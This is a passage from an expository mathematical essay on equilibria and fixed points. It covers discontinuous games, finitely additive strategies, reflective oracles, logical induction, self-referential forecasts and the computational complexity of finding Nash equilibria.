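Khan and colleagues illustrate this with two shops on a road that runs from 0 to 1. Customers are spread evenly along the road and go to the nearest shop. One shop must choose a location from 0 to 0.8, and the other a location from 0.8 to 1. If both choose 0.8, they share the customers equally. The right shop always does best at 0.8. The left shop's share rises toward 80% as it approaches 0.8 but drops to half at 0.8 itself, so it has no best location and the game has no equilibrium. If a tie instead gives the left shop 80% of the customers and the right shop 20%, then both choosing 0.8 is an equilibrium.

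In general, Simon and Zame replace the payoffs at each jump with a convex set that contains all the limits of nearby payoffs. Some choice of payoffs from these sets, called an endogenous sharing rule, gives the game an equilibrium in mixed strategies. As before, we can take a limit of equilibria in finite games. The limiting strategies may not earn the limiting payoffs under the original rules, but we can choose payoffs from the convex sets so that they do. *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) states the theorem for a bounded payoff correspondence with non-empty, compact, convex values and a closed graph, and extends it to payoffs that depend on a random state.

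The method fills a jump in payoffs with a convex set, much as jumps in best responses are filled when applying Kakutani's theorem. The mixtures that fill a jump in best responses were already allowed, as were a reflective oracle's random answers at ties. Filling a jump in payoffs, however, changes the rules of the game unless they left the payoff there open. In the one-player game, the method allows any payoff from 0 to 1 for choosing 1. The solution is then to choose 1 and receive 1, which the original rules don't allow.

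This is a serious limitation in an auction, where the rule for ties is part of the game. But Khan and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Jeroen Swinkels that the choice of rule doesn't matter in a large class of auctions. They also adapt an example by Stinchcombe in which a dominant action is no longer dominant under the new rule. Suppose a player earns *a* for choosing any positive number *a* up to 1, but 2 for choosing 0. Choices near 0 earn almost nothing, so a sharing rule may set the payoff at 0 to zero. The player then chooses 1 and earns 1, although choosing 0 in the original game would have earned 2.

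### Probabilities that are only finitely additive

Khan and colleagues keep the payoffs unchanged and enlarge the set of mixed strategies. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means the probability of a union of countably many disjoint sets is the sum of their probabilities. Khan and colleagues require additivity only for finitely many disjoint sets, and they assign a probability to every set of actions.

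The player who wants to be just under 1 then has an optimal strategy, which assigns probability 1 to every interval from 1 − ε up to but not including 1. Its expected payoff is at least 1 − ε for every positive ε, so it is 1, and no single action earns as much. The strategy is not countably additive. It assigns probability zero to the numbers from 0 up to 1/2, from 1/2 up to 2/3, from 2/3 up to 3/4, and so on, but these sets together contain every number below 1 and so have total probability 1.

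With such strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, whatever the number of players or actions. Here an equilibrium means that no player can gain by switching to a single action. The proof starts from Nash's theorem for finite sets of actions, as did the construction of a reflective oracle from finite games. A strategy assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each set of actions, so the space of strategies is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. We let the finite sets grow so that they eventually include any given action. Strategies converge only if the expected value of every bounded function converges, so no payoff can jump in the limit. Any deviation that is profitable in the limit would therefore already be profitable in some finite game that contains it.

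A joint distribution is harder to define. Suppose Ann and Bob play the game where the player who names the larger whole number wins, and each uses a strategy that gives probability zero to every finite set. For any fixed choice of Bob's number, Ann's is larger with probability 1, so Ann always wins if we average over her number first and then over Bob's, but Bob always wins if we average in the other order. Khan and colleagues argue that this problem led to a false theorem that Samuel Karlin published in 1950. They give a zero-sum game in which both players appear to get −1 if each works out a best response by averaging over one player's choice and then the other's.

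To avoid this, they make the joint distribution part of the equilibrium. It must agree with independent choices on the probability that Ann's number lies in one set and Bob's in another, but this does not fully determine it. In the game of naming numbers, where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, Ann's expected payoff can be anything from −1 to 1. Every such distribution is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to a fixed number is certain to lose. Limits of equilibria in finite games give Ann only −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether her largest available number is less than, equal to or greater than Bob's.

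The ambiguity at ties therefore remains. Simon and Zame put it in the payoffs, and Khan and colleagues put it in the joint distribution. In the Sion–Wolfe game, Khan and colleagues find an equilibrium with value 2/5 if the players' finite sets are equal, and one with value 1/3 if the minimizer can get closer to 1/2. A zero-sum game can thus have several equilibrium payoffs, which is impossible in a finite zero-sum game. Khan and colleagues accept this and argue that a game on a continuum is incomplete until we know which large finite games it represents.

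Their main objection to conditions like Reny's is that these conditions exclude important jumps, so that the theory "succeeds by assumption where it should succeed by argument." They also give a game in which each player earns 4 in a countably additive equilibrium but 6 in a finitely additive one. To earn 6, each player has to choose a number just under 1, and both get nothing if either chooses exactly 1.

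Defenders of countable additivity can reply that ordinary strategies come close enough to equilibrium in this example. If both players choose 0.999, they earn about 5.99 and neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching. This reply also works for the one-player game, but not for the Sion–Wolfe game, which has no ε-equilibrium for small ε. There, defenders can regard the gap between 1/3 and 3/7 as a fact about the game, since it measures the advantage of replying to a player who has already committed to a strategy.

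They can also object that nobody can write down a finitely additive strategy of the new kind. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, call these probabilities "extremely nonconstructive objects" and consider solutions based on them impossible to use explicitly. The proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice. We can describe the strategy "just under 1" well enough to find its payoff in our example, but not to give the probability of every set of numbers.

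Aspect and Ewerhart warn about finite approximations. On some grids that don't include 1/2, they adjust the payoffs slightly to preserve the two lines of ties. One adjustment gives a limiting value of 1/2, which is outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7. This result doesn't count against Khan and colleagues, who keep the original payoffs. Their finite sets eventually contain 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so both players can use the strategies that guarantee the original bounds.

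### Information lost in the limit

A game with continuous payoff functions can also lack an equilibrium. Greinecker and colleagues describe a signalling game essentially due to Eric van Damme and Alejandro Manelli. A fair coin determines Ann's type t, which is −1 or 1. Ann learns her type and chooses a number a from −1 to 1. Bob sees a, but not t, and chooses b, which is −1 or 1. Ann's payoff is −|t − b + a| and Bob's is ab.

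Bob wants b to have the same sign as a, and is indifferent if a = 0. Ann wants b to equal her type t and a to be close to zero. If her type is 1, a small positive a makes Bob choose 1, and she gets −a. If her type is −1, a small negative a makes Bob choose −1, which works equally well for her. In both cases she could do better with a value of a closer to zero, so only a = 0 could be optimal. But if both types choose 0, Bob can't tell them apart. Whatever he does, at least one type expects a payoff of −1 or less and would do better with a small nonzero a.

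The game therefore has no equilibrium in which Bob responds optimally to every choice Ann might make. It does have a Nash equilibrium in which Ann avoids numbers near zero because Bob would respond badly to them.

Bob doesn't care about Ann's type, and uses her number only to coordinate with it. If Ann plays t/n and Bob copies its sign, b always equals t. As n grows, a tends to 0 and b still equals t, but no ordinary strategies produce this limiting outcome, because Bob can't learn t from a = 0. Finitely additive strategies preserve the information, because Ann can choose "just above 0" or "just below 0" according to her type, and Bob can still copy the sign.

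Greinecker and colleagues keep countable additivity but assume that each player sees a noisy signal of earlier actions, and that the signal's probability density changes continuously with those actions. A tiny change in a can then no longer reveal Ann's type. Under this assumption and some conditions on actions and payoffs, they prove that equilibria exist in which players respond optimally throughout the game. The assumption excludes the signalling game and any other game in which one player exactly observes another's choice from a continuum.

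## Self-referential predictions that jump

A prediction can affect the outcome it predicts. If a small change in the prediction makes the outcome jump, there may be no correct prediction, just as a game whose payoffs jump may have no equilibrium. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering at random when the queried probability v equals the threshold p. Other approaches make the outcome depend continuously on the prediction, or require only a weaker kind of correctness.

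### Two rules with no consistent answers

Suppose an oracle had to answer 1 when v > p and 0 otherwise, including at ties, so that it could never answer randomly. For the liar machine, where v = 1 − x, the only correct x is 1 − p. That is a random answer for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, so no answer satisfies the rule.

Other fixed rules for ties also fail. Tossing a fair coin works for the liar with threshold 1/2, but the liar with threshold 0.3 requires x = 0.7. Answering 1 with probability 1 − p at every tie works for all the liars, but the machine that returns 1 only if two calls about itself both return 0 requires x ≈ 0.293 when its threshold is 1/2. The right probability depends on the machine as well as the threshold p, so no rule based on p alone works for every machine. Fallenstein and colleagues' definition leaves the probability at a tie open, and the fixed point determines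 it.

An oracle that revealed v exactly would fail on a machine K that queries its own v, then returns 0 if v ≥ 1/2 and 1 otherwise. K would always receive the same number, so v would have to be 0 or 1, but K returns 1 when v = 0 and 0 when v = 1. Filling the jump with a convex set, as in Kakutani's theorem, would give the solution v = 1/2, but K cannot produce this mixture because its code returns 0 when v = 1/2.

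The contradiction disappears if K has access only to approximations of v. Suppose K receives the results of 101 independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability v, and returns 0 if most of them are heads and 1 otherwise. Its probability of returning 1 is about 0.98 at v = 0.4, 0.58 at v = 0.49, 0.5 at v = 0.5 and 0.02 at v = 0.6. This probability falls steeply but continuously as v increases, and its graph meets the diagonal at v = 1/2. More tosses make the graph steeper without creating a jump.

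The same holds for any program that always halts after a limited number of random approximations whose probabilities vary continuously with v. A program that decides with certainty whether v ≥ 1/2 would need ever better approximations, and it might never finish at v = 1/2.

A reflective oracle lets K find v by binary search, but this doesn't restore the contradiction, because the first query has threshold 1/2 and its answer may be random if v = 1/2. If K returns the opposite of that answer, it is the liar machine.

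### Smoothing the threshold

One way to get continuity is to replace the threshold with a ramp. Brouwer's theorem is then enough to prove that an oracle exists. For a machine that almost surely halts, an oracle with a ramp of width ε answers 0 if v is below p − ε/2 and 1 if v is above p + ε/2. Between those two values, its probability of answering 1 rises linearly from 0 to 1.

For the liar with p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the ramp runs from 0.25 to 0.35, so x = (v − 0.25)/0.1. Combining this with v = 1 − x gives

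v = 0.35/1.1 ≈ 0.318,

where an exact reflective oracle would give 0.3. The smoothed oracle answers 0 about 32% of the time, and this answer is wrong because v is above 0.3. In general v = (p + ε/2)/(1 + ε), so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. At ε = 0.01, v is about 0.302.

An agent that uses a smoothed oracle to choose between two actions can lose some utility. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and action 1 is better by d, the agent's machine has v = 1/2 + d/2. When d is at most ε, the agent takes the worse action with probability 1/2 − d/(2ε), for an average loss of d/2 − d²/(2ε). When d is above ε, there is no loss. The loss is largest at d = ε/2, where it equals ε/8, so agents with a smoothed oracle play an (ε/8)-equilibrium.

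For example, in the version of Matching Pennies where Even wins 3 points when both pennies show heads, both players show heads with probability 1/3 in equilibrium. With ε = 0.1 and payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Even shows heads with probability 0.358 and Odd with probability 0.314. Each could gain a little over 0.01 by always showing tails instead.

In an online discussion of an early version of reflective oracles, Fallenstein gave the rule of thumb that exact optimality generally requires Kakutani's theorem, because the optimal choice can jump. One participant had suggested that Brouwer's theorem would be enough if the oracle had no threshold. For instance, an oracle that answers 1 with probability v needs no set-valued map. This oracle is the ramp with p = 1/2 and ε = 1, and it gives a program only a sample of another program's behaviour.

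Some sequence of smoothed oracles with ε tending to zero converges to an exact reflective oracle. For the liar with p = 0.3, x tends to 0.7, the exact oracle's value.

### Traders that respond continuously

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) restricts the users of the predictions instead. It presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before they are proved or refuted, and revises these probabilities day by day. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit, where exploiting the prices roughly means making unbounded profits while risking only a bounded loss.

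The sentences can be about the prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more leaves no price at which the market clears. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require the number of shares a trader buys or sells to be a continuous function of the prices. Traders can build these functions from prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by numbers that are at least 1.

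For example, a trader might buy one share at prices up to 49 cents, sell one at prices from 51 cents, and change its order steadily in between, so that at 50 cents it neither buys nor sells. With several sentences, the order for one can depend on the prices of the others, so Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem. Their map adds the number of shares bought to each price, subtracts the number sold, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. They admit that adding shares to a price is odd, but at a fixed point the trader can't profit from any trade it still makes, whether or not the sentence is true. If it still buys shares in a sentence, their price must be $1, and if it still sells them, their price must be $0.

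Continuity also makes approximate prices good enough. Near a fixed point, the trader's possible profit is close to zero, so the algorithm can choose prices that are rational numbers and limit the profit to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps the total over all days below $1. To protect the market against every efficient trader, the algorithm limits each trader's losses, combines the traders into one, and sets prices against that combined trader.

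Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows. If it were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, with orders that shrink to zero as the price rises from 79 to 80 cents. Every share it bought would pay $1. By waiting for each purchase to pay out before making the next, it could make unlimited profits with little risk. Similarly, a trader that sells shares rules out prices that stay too high.

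The liar machine with threshold 0.8 also returns 1 with probability 0.8, but its randomness comes from the oracle. A logical inductor can be deterministic, in which case each χₙ is definitely true or false, depending on whether its price falls just below 80 cents. The prices come so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from predicting which side they will fall on.

The restriction applies only to the traders, since the truth of χₙ still jumps at 80 cents. A logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices are therefore reliable only up to a margin. If a price lies between two bounds and is at least that margin away from both, the inductor learns to assign a probability near 1 to the statement that the price lies between them. The margin can shrink over time, but a price right at a bound has no such guarantee.

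A logical inductor's conditional beliefs can differ sharply at such a bound. Take a sentence that is true if and only if its price on some later day is below 50 cents. The inductor assigns the sentence a probability near 0 given that the later price is exactly 50 cents, because the sentence would then be false, but roughly 0.5 given only that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents.

### A truth predicate with open intervals

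Another approach weakens what a system must know about its own predictions. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot contain its own truth predicate, meaning a predicate that applies to the name of a sentence exactly when the sentence is true. If it did, the liar sentence ("this sentence is false") would be true exactly when it is false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced that Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found a partial way around this result. They replace truth with probability, and show that a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to that language's own sentences.

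Let P(φ) be the probability of the sentence φ. The reflection principle is that, for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

In other words, the reasoner is certain of every true statement that puts one of its probabilities strictly between two fractions.

Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P(G) < 0.3. If P(G) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. So P(G) = 0.3. The reasoner is certain that P(G) lies in any given open interval around 0.3, such as (0.299, 0.301), but it assigns probability 0.3 to P(G) being below 0.3.

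The principle would be contradictory if it also covered closed intervals, which include their endpoints. With a = b = 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

The existence proof uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. The correspondence maps each P to the set of coherent probability assignments that are certain of every statement of the form a < P(φ) < b that is true of P. Each set is convex because mixtures of such assignments are also certain of these statements. The graph is closed because, if the limit of a sequence has P(φ) strictly between a and b, so do all sufficiently late terms. The assignments paired with those terms are therefore certain of the statement, and so is their limit. With a closed interval, P(φ) could lie inside it only in the limit, and every earlier assignment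 could be uncertain of the statement. The definition of a reflective oracle uses the strict inequalities v > p and v < p for the same reason.

This approach can make the reasoner certain of a false sentence. Let H be a sentence that is true exactly when P(H) < 1. If P(H) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that and hence of H, which is a contradiction. Therefore P(H) = 1, and H is false. However, the reasoner's mistake about P(H) is smaller than any positive fraction.

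Some mistake or gap of this kind is unavoidable. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) discusses two principles that one might want for certainty. Factivity means that whatever has probability 1 is true, and necessitation means that whatever one can prove has probability 1. They contradict each other on H. If P(H) = 1, then H is true by factivity, which means that P(H) < 1, a contradiction. This proves that P(H) < 1, which is H itself, so P(H) = 1 by necessitation. This is the Kaplan–Montague paradox. One family of theories of truth gives up factivity, and another gives up necessitation.

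Christiano and his coauthors compare their approach with two older responses to Tarski. One discusses the truth of a language only in a richer language. The other treats sentences like the liar as neither true nor false, but the language then cannot express that a sentence is undefined. They argue that using probabilities gives up little by comparison, since in practice we already have to treat most meaningful claims as uncertain.

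### Published forecasts

Economists met the same problem in the 1950s. People's reactions to a published forecast may make it wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), argued that a correct public forecast can still exist if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast. Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections that year in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. Some voters may switch to the candidate who is ahead in the forecast, and others to the one who is behind. If f(y) is the share of the vote that a candidate receives after a forecast of y is published, a fixed point of f is a forecast that remains correct after voters react to it.

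Suppose a candidate would get 52% without a forecast, and voters sympathise with the underdog, so that f(y) = 0.52 − 0.2(y − 0.5). If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets only 51.6%. The correct forecast is 0.62/1.2, or about 51.7%.

This argument assumes that the result changes continuously with the forecast, but it may not. Suppose voters react only to whether the candidate's forecast is above 50%. If it is, some supporters stay at home and the candidate gets 48%. Otherwise the candidate gets 52%. Every forecast above 50% is then too high, and every other forecast is too low. The pollster can't fix this by choosing a forecast at random, because voters see the chosen number and react to it.

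A private oracle could fix this problem. Suppose each voter separately asks the oracle whether the candidate will get at least half the vote or at most half, and it answers "at least" with probability x, independently for each voter. Voters who hear "at least" behave as they would after a forecast above 50%, and the rest behave as they would after a lower one. In a large electorate, the candidate's share is then close to 0.52 − 0.04x. At x = 1/2, the expected share is exactly 50%, so both answers are correct about it, as they are for a reflective oracle at a tie.

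The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982 that Simon should not have used Brouwer's theorem. Votes come in whole numbers, so f is defined only at finitely many points, where every function is continuous. f can be extended to a continuous function on the whole segment, but a fixed point of that extension may not be a possible election result. Simon replied that scientists routinely use continuous variables to approximate discrete ones, and that a forecast only has to be approximately right.

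Aubert is right that continuity alone doesn't establish anything about a finite electorate, but Simon's conclusion still holds approximately if small changes in the forecast have small effects. Suppose a million people vote, and raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than 99 votes. The result minus the forecast is at least zero for a forecast of 0 votes and at most zero for a forecast of a million. Somewhere in between, raising the forecast by one vote takes this difference from at least zero to at most zero. That step changes the difference by at most 100, so one of the two forecasts is wrong by at most 50 votes. By contrast, for the voters who care only about who is ahead, raising the forecast from 500,000 to 500,001 changes the result by 40,000 votes, and the best forecast is wrong by 20,000.

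Whether voters' combined response changes gradually with the published prediction is an empirical question about voters. If different people react at different points, one at 50.1% and another at 50.6%, the combined response is gradual even though each person's reaction is abrupt. If a newspaper reports only the predicted winner, the combined response may jump when the prediction crosses 50%.

### Conditioning on actions of probability zero

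Continuity can also fail inside an agent's own reasoning. Suppose an agent treats its action as evidence about what others will do. It then needs the conditional probability

P(b | a) = P(a and b) / P(a)

that the other player does b, given that the agent does a. If the agent is certain not to do a, this is zero divided by zero.

When an agent is certain to cooperate, taking a limit doesn't settle the value of defecting. For example, in one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. In one sequence of beliefs, both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. In another, both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and the agent defects alone with probability ε. As ε tends to zero, both sequences converge to certainty that both players cooperate. But given that the agent defects,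 the other player always defects in the first sequence and always cooperates in the second. Defecting therefore appears to earn 1/3 in the first sequence, so the agent should cooperate, but 1 in the second, so it should defect. Mixing the two sequences can produce any conditional probability that the other player defects.

Game theorists have a similar difficulty in games with several moves, where players learn from each other's actions. *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2015) describes an equilibrium as a joint fixed point of strategies and beliefs. The strategies must be optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule "whenever possible". After an action of probability zero, Bayes' rule doesn't determine the beliefs. A stricter concept, sequential equilibrium,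 requires beliefs to be limits of the beliefs that arise when every action has positive probability, but different limits are still possible.

A reflective oracle supplies a value for the conditional probability P(b | a) even when P(a) is zero. Let R be a machine that simulates both players repeatedly until the agent does a, then returns 1 if the other player did b and 0 otherwise. If P(a) is positive, R almost surely halts, and it returns 1 with probability P(b | a). If P(a) is zero, R runs forever, and the oracle may use any number from 0 to 1 in place of the undefined P(b | a).

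*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines an equilibrium concept that allows this freedom. Its agents predict their own actions together with everyone else's, and choose the action that would be the best news. To define the missing probabilities, the paper approximates an agent's beliefs by a sequence of beliefs that give every action positive probability. It then takes the limits of their conditional probabilities, assuming these limits exist. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is optimal given beliefs completed in this way, and the beliefs match what happens. If two copies of an agent use the first sequence above, they both cooperate, and nothing they observe contradicts their beliefs.

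Every Nash equilibrium is a subjective embedded equilibrium, since an agent may believe that its deviation implies nothing about the others. Nash's theorem therefore guarantees that every finite game has a subjective embedded equilibrium. But for pure strategies, the concept is as permissive as the evidential equilibrium in the *MIRIx Stanford report*, since an agent may expect any possible reply to a deviation, and that expectation can justify not deviating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

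A narrower concept, the embedded equilibrium, gives all agents one distribution q describing how their behaviour is related, for example because they are copies of each other. Agents use the true conditional probabilities for actions that have positive probability, and q's conditional probabilities for actions that have probability zero. This picks out a single value, but the jump remains. Suppose q makes defection strong evidence that the other player also defects. If each player defects independently with probability 0.01, the true probabilities apply, so a player who defects should expect the other to cooperate 99% of the time. Defecting then earns about 0.99 and cooperating 0.66. If the probability of defecting is exactly zero, q applies instead, and defecting appears to earn little more than 1/3.

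If q is fixed in advance, there may be no embedded equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose to stay or go. Ann gets 1 if she stays. If she goes, she gets 3 if Bob also goes and 0 if he stays. Bob gets 1 for staying and 0 for going, whatever Ann does, so he stays. Let q assign a probability of 0.9 to Bob going if Ann goes.

- If Ann is certain to stay, q applies to going, which appears to earn 2.7, so staying is not optimal.
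- If Ann is certain to go, the true probabilities apply to going, which earns 0. Staying would earn 1.
- If Ann mixes, the true probabilities apply to both actions, and staying is strictly better, so she should not mix.

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which both stay, and this is also an embedded equilibrium for a different q that treats the players as unrelated. With the original q, the best-response map does not have a closed graph, because staying is Ann's best response for every positive probability of going but not when that probability is zero. Subjective embedded equilibria avoid this problem because they allow every possible completion, much as a reflective oracle allows every answer at a tie.

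### Solutions that cannot change continuously

Even when a correct prediction always exists, a small change in a program may force a large change in the prediction. Let c be a number from −1 to 1, and let M be a machine that works as follows. If c is positive, M returns 1 with probability c. If c is negative, M returns 0 with probability |c|. Otherwise it returns the oracle's answer to (M, 1/2). So c pushes M towards one output, and M confirms the oracle's answer the rest of the time. Then

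v = c + (1 − c)x if c ≥ 0, and v = (1 − |c|)x if c < 0.

The answer x = 0 is correct as long as v is at most 1/2, which holds up to c = 1/2. The answer x = 1 is correct from c = −1/2 upwards. Between these values there is also a solution with v = 1/2:

| c | Solutions for x |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| −0.2 | 0, 0.625 and 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.375 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
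| 0.6 | 1 |

On a graph, the solutions form a single curve shaped like a backwards Z. It runs along the bottom to c = 1/2, doubles back to the top at c = −1/2, then continues along the top. The curve has no gaps, but we can't choose one solution for each c continuously. The choice must be 0 when c is below −1/2 and 1 when c is above 1/2. If we stay at 0 for as long as possible, x jumps to 1 just after c = 1/2, and v jumps from 1/2 to 1. If we leave the bottom earlier, x jumps earlier. If we then lower c and stay at 1 for as long as possible, x jumps back to 0 only when c falls below −1/2, so the behaviour of M at c = 0 can depend on where we started.

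Some jumps in the oracle's answers matter less than others. If a machine ignores the oracle and returns 1 with probability 1/2 + t, the answer to a query about it with threshold 1/2 jumps from 0 to 1 as t passes zero, but v changes smoothly, and both answers are correct at the jump. The jump matters more for M because it also changes what M does.

Smoothing the threshold into a ramp of width 0.1 doesn't remove the forced jump, but makes it happen slightly earlier. x = 0 remains a solution up to c = 0.45, and x = 1 is a solution from c = −0.45 onward.

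Drawing the whole oracle at random helps in this example. For c between −1/2 and 1/2, we could choose an oracle that has x = 1 with probability c + 1/2, and otherwise choose one that has x = 0. Each oracle is correct about M when M uses it, and the overall probability that M returns 1 varies continuously with c. This requires every program to use the same random draw.

The equilibrium of a game can jump in the same way. Suppose two players each choose high or low, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. Each also gets a bonus of c for choosing high, which is a penalty if c is negative. Both choosing low is an equilibrium when c ≤ 1, and both choosing high is an equilibrium when c ≥ −1. Only the first of these is an equilibrium when c is below −1, and only the second when c is above 1, so the players' equilibrium must jump at some point as c rises from below −1 to above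 1.

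## How hard it is to find a fixed point

We can use Sperner's lemma to find an approximate fixed point by walking from room to room through the doors until the walk stops. The walk always ends, but it can be very long. If we cut each side of the triangle into 2ⁿ parts, we get 4ⁿ small triangles, so each extra binary digit of precision multiplies the number of rooms by four. Finding an equilibrium of a game has the same problem. Finding a reflective oracle is even harder, because a program can only make guesses that eventually settle, and it can't detect when they have.

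### Following a path

A program can carry out each step of the walk quickly, since it only has to apply f at the corners of one room to find that room's doors. It can also tell which way to go without remembering where it has been, because a walk that enters a room with the label 1 on its left always leaves with the label 1 on its left. Each room therefore has at most one predecessor and at most one successor.

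In 1994 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou used this as the model for a general problem called End-of-Line. It concerns a graph with 2ⁿ vertices, too many to list. Two small circuits compute the predecessor and the successor of any vertex, if it has them. We know one vertex that has a successor but no predecessor, and the task is to find another vertex that has a predecessor or a successor but not both. There must be one, because the path from the known vertex has to end somewhere.

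PPAD is the class of search problems that a program can translate into End-of-Line in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every other problem in PPAD translates into it in the same way. The better-known class NP doesn't suit equilibria because it consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

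In the mid-2000s Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium (to within a tiny error when the exact probabilities are irrational) is PPAD-complete for games with several players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two players. Two-player games had looked easier because linear programming gives the probabilities once we know which actions each player uses. But a player with N actions could use any of 2ᴺ − 1 sets of them. The problem stays hard even if every payoff is 0 or 1. According to *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026), Liu and Sheng proved this for payoff tables in which the number of 1s per row and column grows only like log N.

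To prove that equilibria are this hard to find, Daskalakis and his coauthors turn the path in End-of-Line into a continuous map on a cube, whose approximate fixed points all lie near ends of paths. They then build a game whose players compute this map with their probabilities. For example, one player's probability must equal the sum of two others', much as the copies in the game built from oracle queries must match their main player.

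Some players compare two probabilities a and b. They choose 1 if a is larger and 0 if b is larger, but like a reflective oracle, they may do anything if a = b. No game could force a fixed answer at ties, because we could then build a liar machine out of players, and that game would have no equilibrium, which Nash's theorem rules out. The proof handles ties by evaluating the map at many nearby points and averaging the results, so that ties affect only a few of them.

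### Exact equilibria

An approximate equilibrium can be far from every exact one. Suppose a player gets a payoff of 1 for one action and 0.999 for another. Always choosing the second is a 0.001-equilibrium, but in the only exact equilibrium the player always chooses the first.

The differences that matter can be much smaller than 0.001. With three or more players, a game can force one probability to be the square of another. Squaring 1/2 ten times in this way gives a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁸, and a player's best action may depend on whether that probability is exactly zero. A small game can therefore have approximate equilibria with a tiny error that are far from every exact equilibrium.

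Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP, which contains the problems that translate into finding an exact fixed point of a map built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Nash's map is of this kind, and they proved that finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete. They also showed that even a rough approximation to an exact equilibrium would let us decide whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem for which they knew of no polynomial-time method. If the map may multiply only by constants, the class shrinks to PPAD. This is consistent with the two-player case, where a game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities.

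### How good an approximation we can find quickly

When all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a simple method due to Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Papadimitriou finds a 1/2-equilibrium of any two-player game. The method starts with any action for Ann, finds a best response for Bob, and then finds a best response for Ann to Bob's action. Bob plays his action, and Ann plays each of her two actions with probability 1/2. One of Ann's actions is a best response to Bob's, so she can gain at most 1/2 by switching. Bob's action is a best response to her other action, so he can also gain at most 1/2.

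Researchers had lowered this error to 0.3393 by 2008 and to 1/3 by 2023. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowers it to about 0.30954. OpenAI's Codex proposed the candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee.

For any fixed error ε, we can find an ε-equilibrium if we allow more time. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that if we draw a number of actions proportional to (log N)/ε² at random from each player's equilibrium strategy, and each player mixes evenly over their drawn actions, the result is likely to be an ε-equilibrium. A program can find one without knowing the equilibrium by trying all pairs of lists of that length, since Nash's theorem guarantees that some pair will work. The running time is N raised to a power proportional to (log N)/ε², which is called quasi-polynomial because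 the exponent grows only slowly with N.

Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some small fixed ε we can't do much better than the method of 2003, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which says that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, studies errors that shrink as the game grows. Earlier arguments had not ruled out an exponent proportional to 1/ε, but Golowich shows that the 2003 method, whose exponent is proportional to 1/ε², is essentially optimal as long as ε stays well above 1/√N. The proof also assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, and an OpenAI preprint reported a proof of that conjecture in September 2026.

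The guarantees get worse with more players. The classical polynomial-time method for k players guarantees an error of at most 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 for ten players. An error of 1 is no guarantee. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, prove that, again under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, no fixed error below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every number of players.

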